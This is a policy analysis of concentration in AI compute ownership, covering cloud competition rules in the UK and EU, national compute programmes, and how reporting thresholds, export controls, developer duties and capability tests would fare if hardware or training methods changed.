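Governments can add operators without any change in chips or training methods. Competition authorities are trying to make it easier for customers to leave the largest cloud companies, and many countries are paying for their own AI data centres. Some of these governments also want a few large operators to help them oversee AI.

### Making it easier to leave a cloud provider

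The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished a 22-month investigation of cloud services in July 2025. Amazon and Microsoft each received up to 40% of UK customers' cloud spending, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), and Google was a distant third. Mondaq's *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions* (2026) reports that customers hardly ever switched, partly because each cloud works differently and partly because providers charge "egress fees" for moving data out. The CMA also found that Microsoft charged Amazon and Google much more for some of its software than it charged its own cloud customers.

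The investigators recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let it impose binding rules on their cloud businesses. In March 2026 the CMA's board chose not to start that process and relied instead on commitments from the two companies, which Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation* (2026) calls non-binding. They agreed to drop egress fees for customers who switch, lower them for customers who use several clouds, and connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

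In October the CMA said both companies had made material improvements but needed to do more. It also proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software, with a final decision due by February 2027. A formal cloud investigation remains possible, although a Microsoft spokesperson quoted in The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip* took the update as an acknowledgement that the company's cloud position doesn't justify one. The CMA continued its work on 19 November by asking developers how they manage user identities and deploy software across clouds, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026).

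None of this is designed to produce many more operators. In its provisional findings, quoted in Engadget's *UK seeks greater regulatory power over Microsoft and Amazon Web Services*, the CMA said there "may be a natural limit to the number of providers" that can compete effectively. The CMA's *Summary of final decision* gives two reasons: a new provider that fails can't recover most of what it spent on data centres and servers, and larger providers have lower average costs.

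Egress fees also matter much less for frontier training than for ordinary business computing. At 5 cents a gigabyte, for example, moving a training set of 15 trillion tokens (about 60 terabytes of plain text) would cost $3,000, compared with about $105 million to rent the chips for a GPT-4-sized run. A company moving 10 petabytes of customer records would pay $500,000. Abolishing the fee might lead that company to switch to a smaller cloud, but it would hardly affect where OpenAI trains.

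The EU has made similar rules compulsory. Its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, is based on the premise that customers find it too hard to leave a cloud provider, not on a finding against any one company. A provider can demand at most two months' notice and normally has to complete the move within 30 days. Until 12 January 2027 it can charge a departing customer only what the move costs it, and after that it can charge nothing. Customers who use two clouds side by side may still have to pay the cost of transfers between them.

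#### The partnerships between clouds and developers

Investment ties frontier developers to their clouds more than egress fees do. In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff reported a year later that the cloud companies had received rights such as equity, shares of revenue and some control or exclusivity, and that the developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' clouds. The staff warned that the deals could make switching harder, limit other developers' access to compute, and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information about their partners.

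The report imposed no remedy and contained no accusation of lawbreaking, and as of late 2026 no one appears to have brought a case to undo the partnerships. OpenAI and Anthropic have found other suppliers anyway. The OECD also finds that enforcement in AI computing has been limited so far, and suggests that authorities make sure their merger rules can apply to partnerships and to deals in which a large firm hires most of a start-up's staff.

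### Which countries have AI compute

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, counted the "cloud regions" (clusters of linked data centres) of three American and three Chinese providers in October 2023. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, of which 101 regions in 30 countries offered Nvidia GPUs. They then sorted countries by the best GPU on offer:

- 17 countries had A100s or H100s, which developers use for training.
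- 13 had only the older V100, better suited to running finished models.
- All the others had no GPUs from these providers.

Providers wouldn't say how many chips each region had, so the census can't show how much compute a country hosts. China had more regions with GPUs than the United States, 27 to 22, but none of China's had H100s. The census also left out TPUs, private clusters and government machines. Finland therefore falls in the last group even though it hosts LUMI, a public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD GPUs. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, is in the middle group.

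A later Oxford census found AI chips in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Of these, 24 had training compute and nine had chips suited only to running models. The first census counted 17 countries with training compute, but part of the increase came from the researchers adding three European providers. Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru all had GPU regions in the first census, but only Brazil still counted in the second.

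More countries can host AI compute without new operators appearing. The first census covered 30 countries with GPUs but was designed to include only six companies. In the second census, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had a domestically owned provider, though ITPro notes that it missed small local providers.

### How many operators national programmes would add

In the table, a large operator is one with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents. A range means the answer depends on who ends up in charge.

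| Programme | Announced scale | Who owns or runs the machines | New large operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| European AI gigafactories | Up to five sites, about 100,000 advanced chips each | Public-private consortia | 0–5 |
| Stargate UAE | 1 gigawatt | G42 builds; OpenAI and Oracle operate | 0–1 |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Several gigawatts over time | State-owned company, with partners including Amazon and xAI | 1 |
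| IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 GPUs by late 2025 | Private Indian providers, which the government subsidises | 0 |
| Public research compute | Usually thousands of chips | Universities and public laboratories, some with donated cloud time | 0 |

That makes between one and seven new large operators if every project is completed at its announced size. There might be ten or so large owners once Cerebras, Anthropic and OpenAI have their own machines, so the new operators would bring the total to 11 to 17. The low end is more likely, since governments often announce more computing than they build.

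The European programme could add the most. A hundred thousand Blackwell chips equal roughly 230,000 H100s, so each gigafactory would be a large site even by American standards. But the EU's planned fund is €20 billion, or about $23 billion. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 0.6 gigawatts across all five sites, less than CoreWeave was running at the end of 2025. The EU also expects private investors to contribute, and an existing cloud company could be one of them.

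In the Gulf, the number of new operators depends on whether one counts the companies that own clusters or those that run them. G42 would be a new large owner in Abu Dhabi, but OpenAI and Oracle are due to run the cluster, so a regulator who wanted billing records would probably ask Oracle. Humain looks more like a new operator, although it has agreements with Amazon and xAI, and some of its capacity may turn out to be theirs.

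India's programme spreads its GPUs over more than a dozen companies. If there were 14, they would average about 2,700 GPUs each. That is too few to trigger the old US reporting duty but more than the roughly 750 that trigger the November 2026 remote-access rule.

Public research machines are smaller still. LUMI's chips each peak at 383 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the whole machine matches about 4,600 H100s. At the utilisation assumed earlier, a GPT-4-sized run would take up the whole machine for almost six months. Lehdonvirta and colleagues thought in 2024 that LUMI might offer a serious alternative to commercial clouds. That now seems true for academic research but not for frontier models. Germany's JUPITER, with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, could do such a run in a little over a month, but it too has to serve many scientists.

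Many programmes depend on the companies they are meant to provide an alternative to. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that governments often build national compute with hyperscalers, so the projects use privately owned infrastructure. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that "sovereignty" packages from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI give a country more control over computing and data, but often rearrange its dependence on foreign suppliers.

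### Competition against oversight

Vipra and Myers West treat concentrated control of compute as a problem in itself, even if it is useful to regulators. Brookings (2026) is more worried about reliance on a few suppliers than about their size, and advises countries to diversify and to insist on interoperable systems. *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that states need some pooled compute of their own, because whoever controls the machines can disregard a government's rules when those rules matter most. If many states followed this advice, there would be more compute operators and owners.

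Sastry, Heim and their colleagues see having few firms as helpful for oversight, but they don't ask governments to keep the number small. Sastry and colleagues also list further concentration of power among the risks of compute governance.

With the current number of operators, the two aims conflict less than one might expect. If courts split each of the five hyperscalers into three, a far more drastic step than anything the CMA or FTC has proposed, each of the 15 successors would own just under 5% of the world's AI compute. Including CoreWeave and xAI, there would be 17 large owners, and a regulator that conducts ten audits a year could audit them all in under two years.

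Some competition remedies might improve oversight. If Google had to separate its cloud business from its AI lab, an independent company would hold records of the lab's compute use.

The FTC staff's worry about sensitive information is harder to reconcile with Heim and colleagues' plan to have cloud providers verify their customers' work. Providers could address this by having a separate compliance team collect the data and share it only with the regulator. Banks already keep some information from their own traders in this way.

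Easier switching between clouds could weaken oversight even if no new operator appears. A developer could leave sooner when its provider asks questions it doesn't want to answer, though a shared list of refused customers would help with this. A developer that routinely uses three clouds also leaves each provider with only part of its record, and common customer identities across clouds might help with that. The CMA's current work on identity management is about customer convenience, but the same technical standards could make it easier to connect one customer's accounts.

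### Do duties on large providers hurt competition?

Heim and colleagues reply that the duties they propose would fall only on very large providers. The strength of that reply depends on how compliance costs compare with a provider's other costs. The table assumes that compliance costs $5 million a year at any size, as in the earlier example. It also uses Epoch AI's modelled cost of $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt and 1.25 kilowatts per H100, which gives about $10,600 a year per chip.

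| Size at which the duty applies | Provider's annual cost | Compliance as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | $1.06 billion | 0.5% |
| 20,000 H100s | $212 million | 2.4% |
| 750 H100s | $8 million | 63% |

Heim and colleagues are right about the first row. A 0.5% compliance cost is small beside the 24% cost disadvantage estimated earlier for a smaller rival, and the smallest providers wouldn't pay it at all. But on these assumptions the cost stays below 1% only for providers with more than about 47,000 H100s. At 20,000 H100s it starts to matter, since it is a quarter to half as large as the hyperscalers' volume discount. At 750, a $5 million cost would keep most newcomers out, though a small provider could probably comply for far less.

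Their reply is weaker when ownership spreads. If competition policy spread most compute across providers with 20,000 chips each, a threshold of 100,000 chips would miss nearly all of it. The regulator would have to lower the threshold, and the duty would then burden the smaller companies that competition policy had helped.

### One rule for every operator

A regulator could avoid some of this cost by requiring every operator to register and auditing only a few. Lehdonvirta and colleagues report that Norway requires data-centre operators to register and give basic details of their capacity and workloads. A standard online form costs much less than an audit. If processing each form cost the regulator $20,000, registering 500 operators would cost $10 million. Auditing ten of them at the earlier figure of $1.04 million each would bring the total to about $20 million, compared with $520 million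 for auditing all 500.

Forms can also help the regulator target its ten audits. Suppose the reports narrowed the search to 50 suspicious operators, including the guilty one. The chance of auditing the guilty operator within a year would rise from 2% to 20%, and the fine needed to deter it would fall from 50 times its gain to five times. This works only if operators report honestly or the regulator can check the reports against sources such as chip vendors' sales records or electricity bills.

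A licence would be stronger. If vendors could sell large numbers of accelerators only to licensed operators, an operator that refused to report could lose its supply of new chips without the regulator having to find it first. The rule would work even with hundreds of operators, provided there were few vendors. If officials were slow or strict, the licence would become a barrier to entry, so a competition authority would reasonably want it to be cheap and nearly automatic for small firms.

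A regulator can therefore use a common rule to find out who has the machines, however many operators there are, but the rule doesn't restore the other advantages of having only a few operators.

### More operators or more countries

A new neocloud in Texas and a new state-owned operator in Riyadh each increase the number of firms by one. The neocloud is subject to the same American law as its competitors, while the Riyadh operator answers to a different government, which may want different things from AI.

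An operator can remain subject to its home country's authority when it builds abroad. If Microsoft opens a data centre in Brazil, Brazil can inspect the building, but the United States can still give orders to the company. Lehdonvirta and colleagues cite the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities demand data from US companies wherever they store it, though they note that such claims are hard to enforce abroad and that other states may contest them. A national programme that rents local capacity from an American hyperscaler therefore gives the host country some control over the machines without ending American control, which creating a domestic operator may do.

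As more countries acquire training compute, it becomes more likely that at least one will have weak rules. Suppose each country with training compute has a 10% chance of tolerating a training run that the others forbid. The chance that at least one would tolerate it is 83% with the 17 countries in the first Oxford census and 92% with the 24 in the second. Governments influence one another, so the chances aren't independent, and many of these countries have too little compute for a frontier run. But the problem is already serious with 17 countries, and breaking up or merging American cloud companies wouldn't change it.

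Governments have other ways to reach a developer abroad. The EU's duties apply to models that companies offer in Europe, wherever they trained them. The United States can attach conditions to chip exports, as it did in November 2025 when it approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced Blackwell chips each to G42 and Humain, subject to security and reporting requirements. That is about 80,000 to 90,000 H100-equivalents each, so neither company would pass the 100,000 mark on those chips alone.

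Those conditions give American officials information about two foreign operators that don't otherwise have to report to them. The officials would get much less information if the same companies bought their next chips from Huawei.

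## How to test whether a lever would survive a hardware change

An assessor can test a lever by listing who holds what share of frontier compute now, adjusting those shares to reflect a possible hardware change, and calculating how much compute the lever would still cover. The example below uses invented round numbers for the shares. A real assessment would use estimates like Epoch AI's.

Suppose that frontier compute amounts to 10 million H100-equivalents.

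- Fifteen large clouds hold 4% each and rent all of it out.
- Five companies hold 6% each and use it only for their own models.
- Fifty small clouds hold 0.2% each, or 20,000 H100-equivalents, and rent it out.

Each operator keeps its machines at a single site. Eight large developers use half of the total. Five of them own their machines, and the other three rent 20% from the large clouds. American export law applies to the vendors of 95% of the chips.

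| Lever | Where the line is | Who must comply | Share of frontier compute covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster reporting | 10^20 operations per second in one data centre, or about 100,000 H100s | 20 operators | 90% |
| Customer identification | Clouds that earn over $1 billion a year from renting out accelerators | 15 clouds | 60% |
| Duties on large developers | Each model trained with more than 10^26 operations | 8 developers | 50% |
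| Chip export controls | A limit on each chip's TPP | Vendors of 95% of chips | 95% |

At the modelled cost of about $10,600 per H100 a year, the $1 billion threshold also comes to roughly 100,000 chips. The thresholds resemble those in real rules, though the federal government has revoked its requirement for clusters. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, counts three states with frontier safety statutes for developers. The percentages overlap, so they can't be added together. For export controls, "covered" means only that a vendor would need permission to ship the chip to a restricted buyer.

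### A new chip with the same operators

Every operator replaces all its accelerators, and nobody's share changes. Google has already done most of this with its TPUs.

| Lever | Who must comply | Share covered | What breaks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster reporting | The same 20 operators | 90%, or 0% if nobody can count the chip's operations | The operations count |
| Customer identification | The same 15 clouds | 60% | Estimates of how much a customer could have computed |
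| Duties on large developers | The same 8 developers | 50%, or 0% if nobody can count operations | The operations count |
| Chip export controls | Vendors of the new chip | 95%, or 0% if the chip has no meaningful TPP | The TPP formula |

The customer duty survives because its threshold is set in dollars. The other three can fail even if the same companies still own the same shares of compute. The owner of a brain-inspired or analogue machine could truthfully say that it had no cluster above 10^20 operations per second. The regulator would still know who the 20 operators are and could set a new threshold in megawatts or in dollars of hardware, but amending the statute might take longer than installing the chips.

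A partial hardware change would weaken a reporting threshold less. If each large operator replaced half of its GPUs, the remaining 200,000 to 300,000 would keep it above the threshold. It would still have to report, although nobody could add the new chips to its total.

Operation counts can mislead even for ordinary digital chips. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a cluster needs about 101,000 H100s to reach the threshold on the 16-bit count but only 50,500 on the 8-bit count. TPP avoids this problem by accounting for the length of the numbers, so an H100's TPP is about 15,800 in either format. A regulator who expects number formats to keep changing would do better with TPP.

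A reporting threshold can become outdated even if its unit still works for new chips. If a new chip is ten times as fast as an H100, each small cloud's 20,000 chips count as 200,000 H100s. Coverage rises to 100%, but 70 firms have to report instead of 20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed a threshold of 10^20 operations per second. Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data* reports that BIS expected its thresholds for clusters and models to capture no more than 15 companies. BIS seems to have understood that this forecast applied only to the chips of 2024, since Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* notes that it planned to update the figures as technology advanced.

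### A new chip with a few new large operators

Now suppose three newcomers each take 5% from the large clouds. One designs a new chip and rents out its own machines, as Cerebras does. The other two are developers that used to rent all their compute and now own most of it.

| Lever | Who must comply | Share covered | What breaks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster reporting | 23 operators | 90% | The regulator's list, until the newcomers report |
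| Customer identification | 16 clouds | 50% | Coverage of developers that buy their own machines |
| Duties on large developers | The same 8 developers | 50% | Comparison with a cloud's bills |
| Chip export controls | The existing vendors and the new one | 95% | Knowledge of who uses chips that a vendor rents out |

All four levers still work as written. Under the quarterly notifications that BIS proposed, the newcomers would appear on the regulator's list within about three months. A regulator that does ten audits a year would take 2.3 years instead of two to audit every operator.

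Customer identification's coverage falls by 10 percentage points because two developers now rent less compute. The regulator could make up for this and raise coverage to 90% by treating companies that supply their own compute as providers, as Heim and colleagues propose.

The percentage doesn't capture the effect on developer duties. Cloud bills used to give the regulator an outside check on 20 of the 50 points that large developers use. Now they cover only 10, and the regulator has to rely on the developers' own records for the rest.

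### The same chips with many mid-sized operators

In the third case the chips stay the same, but the 20 large operators lose half their compute to 100 mid-sized clouds with 45,000 H100-equivalents each.

| Lever | Who must comply | Share covered | What breaks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster reporting | The same 20 operators | 45% | The line of 100,000 H100s |
| Customer identification | The same 15 clouds | 30% | The $1 billion line |
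| Duties on large developers | The same 8 developers | 50% | Finding a developer that fails to report |
| Chip export controls | The same vendors | 95% | Checks on buyers, who now number 170 instead of 70 |

For cluster reporting, operators above the line held 90% of the compute. Half of that moved below the line, leaving 45% above it.

At 30% utilisation, a cloud with 45,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 87 days. Any of the 100 new clouds could therefore host the training of a model large enough to trigger the developer duty without filing a cluster report.

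Coverage can fall further if the large operators differ in size. Suppose ten of them started with 150,000 chips and ten with 750,000. Together they still hold 90%, but when each loses half, the smaller ten drop to 75,000 and stop reporting, so coverage falls to 37.5%. An assessor therefore needs to know how many operators are just above the reporting threshold, as well as how much compute the large operators hold in total.

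Lowering the threshold restores coverage but raises costs. The table is based on the same assumptions as before: $1 million in fixed costs per firm and ten audits a year.

| Reporting line (H100s) | Operators that report | Share covered | Fixed cost of auditing each once | Years between audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20 | 45% | $20 million | 2 |
| 40,000 | 120 | 90% | $120 million | 12 |
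| 20,000 | 170 | 100% | $170 million | 17 |

Moving the threshold to 40,000 costs about $2.2 million per percentage point of coverage gained, and moving it again to 20,000 costs $5 million per point. The regulator would probably stop at 40,000 unless it had reason to think someone was using the small clouds to hide.

The fine needed to deter cheating also rises with the number of operators, if audits are random and always find a breach. With ten audits a year, the fine must exceed twice the gain from breaking the rule if there are 20 operators, and 12 times the gain if there are 120.

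### Hardware or methods that need no large site

New training methods or more efficient chips might let operators do without large sites. In a mild version, the 20 large operators divide their 9 million H100-equivalents among 450 sites of 20,000 each. In a severe version, they also lose half of their compute to 45,000 small owners, who pool it over the internet. The small owners use devices that are each too slow to need an export licence, and half of the large developers' work moves to networks with no company in charge.

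| Lever | Who must comply | Share covered, mild | Share covered, severe | What breaks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster reporting | Nobody | 0% | 0% | The words "one data centre" |
| Customer identification | 15 clouds | 60% | 30% | Compute that owners contribute without renting it out |
| Duties on large developers | 8 developers | 50% | 25% | The assumption that a company trains each model |
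| Chip export controls | The same vendors | 95% | 50% | The speed limit on a single chip |

In the mild version, redrafting the rule to add up everything one company controls would restore cluster reporting. All 20 operators would be above the line again, and coverage would return to 90%. In the severe version, the same redraft would bring coverage back to only 45%.

The executive order required a cluster to be in a single data centre. The 2024 proposal, as quoted by Steptoe, instead defined a cluster as machines "transitively connected" by data-centre networking faster than 300 gigabits per second. If machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster. Under that wording, a company that joined 23 sites with its own fibre might have to report them as one cluster, if officials accepted long-distance fibre as data-centre networking. A group that trains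 over ordinary internet connections clearly wouldn't have to report its machines as one cluster.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that large training runs have suited regulators because pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from data, takes so much compute and energy that officials can see which companies are scaling up and roughly predict how capable the next model will be. Most of that visibility would remain in the mild version, since a developer would still need hundreds of thousands of chips that someone would have to buy, but the severe version would remove much of it.

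### Signs that concentration is failing

An assessor can't wait for a hardware change to finish before redrafting the rules. Four indicators would give some warning.

| Sign | Recent figure | Data source |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the five largest owners | 71% at the end of 2025 | Epoch AI's ownership estimates |
| Number of frontier-scale sites | At most 160 with 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | Epoch AI's data-centre hub; grid and satellite data |
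| Smallest cluster that trains a near-frontier model | 2,048 Nvidia H800s in late 2024 | Developers' technical reports |
| Who buys new hardware | Four or five customers brought in about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue | Vendors' financial filings |

**The top five's share.** Epoch AI's series rose from 63% to 71% in under two years, so it hasn't given any warning yet. It will also react slowly, because it measures every chip that operators already own. If the top five own a share s of the stock and buy a share p of new chips while the stock grows by a factor of g, their new share is

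p + (s − p) / g

If these operators bought only 40% of new chips while the total stock tripled each year, their share would fall from 71% to about 50% in the first year and 43% in the second. With publication delays, a regulator might not notice the drop for a year or more.

**Who buys new hardware.** Purchases change before the stock does, so p is the better early indicator. Epoch AI takes the figure for Nvidia from the company's disclosures. American accounting rules require listed companies to disclose any customer that provides at least 10% of their revenue, though not always by name. A private start-up with a new chip has no such duty, although an assessor would most like to see its first sales.

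Epoch AI's hub is far from complete, so a regulator counting sites would want to check it against electricity data. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 70 megawatts, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole site draws roughly twice as much as its chips, so the regulator could ask grid companies for a list of connections above 140 megawatts. If a new chip did the same work with a tenth of the power, the threshold would fall to 14 megawatts and the list would include many ordinary data centres.

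Ansari adds that infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat, but that power use alone doesn't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. No published study estimates how often infrared imaging would raise false alarms.

**The size of the smallest cluster** that can train a near-frontier model is the most important sign for anyone worried about small sites, but it also has the worst data. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, which came close to the leading models of late 2024, on 2,048 H800s, about 2% of the reporting threshold for clusters. But that figure covers only the final run, not earlier experiments, and many developers no longer publish such details.

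As algorithms improve, the cluster needed to train a model of a given quality will shrink, even if the lever still works. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* puts improvements in algorithmic efficiency at around 400% a year. If that means a fivefold gain, a model that takes 100 days to train on 39,000 H100s this year would need only 7,800 for the same 100 days next year. An assessor should therefore look each year for the smallest cluster that can train a model as good as that year's best.

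Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have lagged the best closed models by four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. This short lag shows that capabilities spread quickly, but it doesn't show that small operators can train such models, because some open models come from companies with large clusters.

The signs are more informative together. If the number of sites grows while the top five's share holds steady, the same operators are probably spreading out, and a rule that covers single data centres needs redrafting. If the share falls and filings show a few large new customers, the regulator mainly has to add names to its list. A falling share without them would suggest that many mid-sized operators are taking over. If the smallest cluster shrinks relative to the frontier, lowering the reporting threshold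 may not help for long.

### What each repair would lose

Four repairs are available when a lever loses coverage. The table applies each of them to the invented example's two hardest cases.

| Repair | Many mid-sized operators | Many small owners, no large site |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the reporting line and apply it to each owner | 90%, with 120 operators | 100%, with more than 45,000 owners |
| Put duties on chip factories or memory makers | 95%, with a handful of firms | 95% if the devices use the same factories or memory |
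| Put duties on developers by size or spending | 50%, with 8 developers | 25%, with 8 developers |
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | Any model the regulator knows about | Any model the regulator knows about |

#### Lower thresholds

Lowering the threshold is the easiest fix to draft and leaves the rest of the rule intact, but the rule loses the narrow scope that kept its burden low. Thresholds for models show how quickly the number of cases can grow. The Institute for Law & AI reports that only two models had used more than 10^23 operations in 2017, and over 200 had done so by 2024.

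Regulators also need to be able to change the threshold quickly. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that Congress authorise interim final rules, which take effect before the public comments on them. It also cites a survey in which American agencies were more likely to review their rules when the law set a clear interval for doing so.

Companies can respond to a lower threshold by staying just below it, for example by training several smaller models and combining their answers. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could also leave much of their work out of the count if the rules exclude repeated calculations and abandoned versions of a model. Any threshold encourages such avoidance, but a lower one gives more companies a reason to try it.

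#### Rules on chip factories or memory makers

Factories and memory makers are few however many operators there are, which makes them attractive to regulators when ownership spreads. Most accelerators for frontier training use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside the processor, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. A regulator could require these suppliers to record every accelerator designer they sell to, then ask each designer who its customers are.

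This repair would leave regulators knowing little about how compute is used. A memory maker doesn't know which data centre its product ends up in, let alone which model someone trains there. The chips most likely to make other rules ineffective might also fall outside this one, since Cerebras and Groq rely on on-chip memory and some optical and analogue devices don't need the most advanced factories. If chip manufacturing becomes less concentrated, as Ansari expects, a rule that takes ten years to set up might come too late.

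#### Duties that depend on a developer's size or spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating the company instead of the model. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The amount is only an illustration. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

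AI developers have been compared to banks. A regulator can approve a pill as a product because it doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But a bank's products can turn risky overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the bank, so its regulator has to watch the whole firm. Similarly, an AI developer might create a risk by guarding an algorithm badly or hiring a saboteur, and examining any single model wouldn't reveal it.

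A threshold based on training compute can miss capable models. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a threshold of 10^26 training operations. OpenAI had just introduced o1 and the smaller o1-mini, which do better on hard problems when they spend more compute on each answer. O1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold, yet it outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding.

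Ball and Ramakrishnan also list questions that a legislature would have to settle before it could count training operations: whether to include the compute used to generate artificial training data, how to treat a run that failed and started again, and whether all later use of a model counts as training if the model keeps learning after its release. Brain-inspired chips that keep adjusting their own weights would make the last question much harder. A duty based on spending avoids all three questions and works with any kind of chip.

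As chips get cheaper, a spending threshold would exempt developers of increasingly capable models. At the modelled cost of $10,600 per H100 a year and 30% utilisation, a developer with $600 million to spend on compute can train a model with about 5 × 10^26 operations. A duty based on operations covers that developer, but one that starts at $1 billion of spending doesn't. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the same budget pays for about 5 × 10^27 operations and the developer is still exempt from the spending-based duty. An operations threshold has the opposite problem, because it covers more firms as prices fall. A law could cover any developer that reaches either threshold.

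A developer might also split its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already handle this problem in other areas, for example by treating banks under common control as one. They add that evasion would be obvious because so few firms are at the frontier. The second argument is persuasive today, but it relies on the concentration that a hardware change might remove.

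Their main worry is that dangerous capabilities could spread to developers well behind the frontier, and they admit they have no very good answer to that. Strict rules on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement, so they favour heavy spending on protecting critical infrastructure. In a decentralised network like the one behind Covenant-72B, probably no contributor would come near $1 billion.

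#### Tests of capability

Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators care about, and they don't depend on the chip, the site or the owner. The EU AI Act already lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match those of models above the compute threshold, however little compute its developer used.

The tests are much less reliable than a count of chips. The Institute for Law & AI points out that scores can change if a tester words a question slightly differently or if the answers were in the model's training data. There is no standard set of tests, and a good result can't prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Changes made after training can also make a test out of date, since they can improve a model as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute would. A model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations might eventually perform like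 one trained with 10^26.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if a company comes under the law only when it finds a dangerous capability, it has a reason not to look for one. A duty to test avoids this problem if it applies to every developer above some other threshold, such as a level of spending or compute. The Institute for Law & AI similarly treats a compute threshold as a filter for deciding which models deserve closer examination.

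A tester also needs access to the model. A regulator can demand access from a company it knows about, and cluster reports or cloud records can help it find companies it doesn't. If thousands of small owners train a model together, the first chance to test it may come when they publish the weights, and by then nobody can recall it.
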